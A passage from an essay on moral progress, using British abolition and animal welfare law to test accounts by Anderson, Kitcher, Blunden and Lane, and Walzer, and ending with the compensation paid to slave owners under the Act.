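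That is hard to accept, and we don't have to accept it in the case of British slavery, because enslaved people objected from the start. Animals are a harder case, because pigs would have little hope if moral views improved only when the victims resisted, as some readers take Anderson to say. But in 1822 Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, even though cattle couldn't ask for such a law. People can sometimes notice a problem on behalf of others by comparing their own values, as Daniel did when he asked why he counted pigs for less than dogs. Comparing values this way is slower and less reliable than hearing from the victims.

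In *Vindicating universalism*, Blunden and Lane (2024) think Anderson and Kitcher need more than a good method. They argue that universal norms help large groups of strangers to cooperate, and do so best when people follow the norms for their own sake. This would give us a reason to value such norms that doesn't depend on how we acquired them. But the slave trade also relied on cooperation among strangers, including investors in Liverpool, insurers in London and buyers in Kingston. The enslaved people did not consent, so the argument from cooperation seems to need something like Anderson's or Kitcher's test.

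### Did abolition extend an old principle or replace it?

Abolitionists often presented their demand as a small one. From 1787 their seal showed a kneeling African man in chains and the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" Their readers already believed that all human beings were children of God and that an Englishman had a right to his liberty. They only had to apply these principles to people they had left out. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* draws on the political theorist Michael Walzer, who thought that most moral progress comes from extending old principles to people who had been excluded, rather than from discovering new ones.

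Abolition was a small revision, then, if we count the principles that people professed, but a huge one if we count what depended on the exclusion, because it changed who could own land, give evidence, keep wages and refuse to work. As with the mother's curfews, the size depends on the description. We have some reason to prefer the second description here. Christians had professed the brotherhood of man for some seventeen centuries while many of them owned slaves, and Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the British campaign was the only lasting movement against slavery to arise independently. If abolition had been a short step from principles that so many people held, we would expect others to have taken it sooner and more than once.

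The Act kept more of the old view of people as property than the seal suggests. To compensate the owners, the government borrowed £20 million, which EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* puts at more than a third of its annual budget. The people they had owned received nothing. Some of the apprentices believed the money had bought their freedom, and they couldn't see why they still had to work for their old masters. Parliament had followed the ordinary rule that the state pays for property it takes, and so had again treated human beings as property. Many abolitionists disliked the payment but accepted it because they doubted the bill could pass without it.
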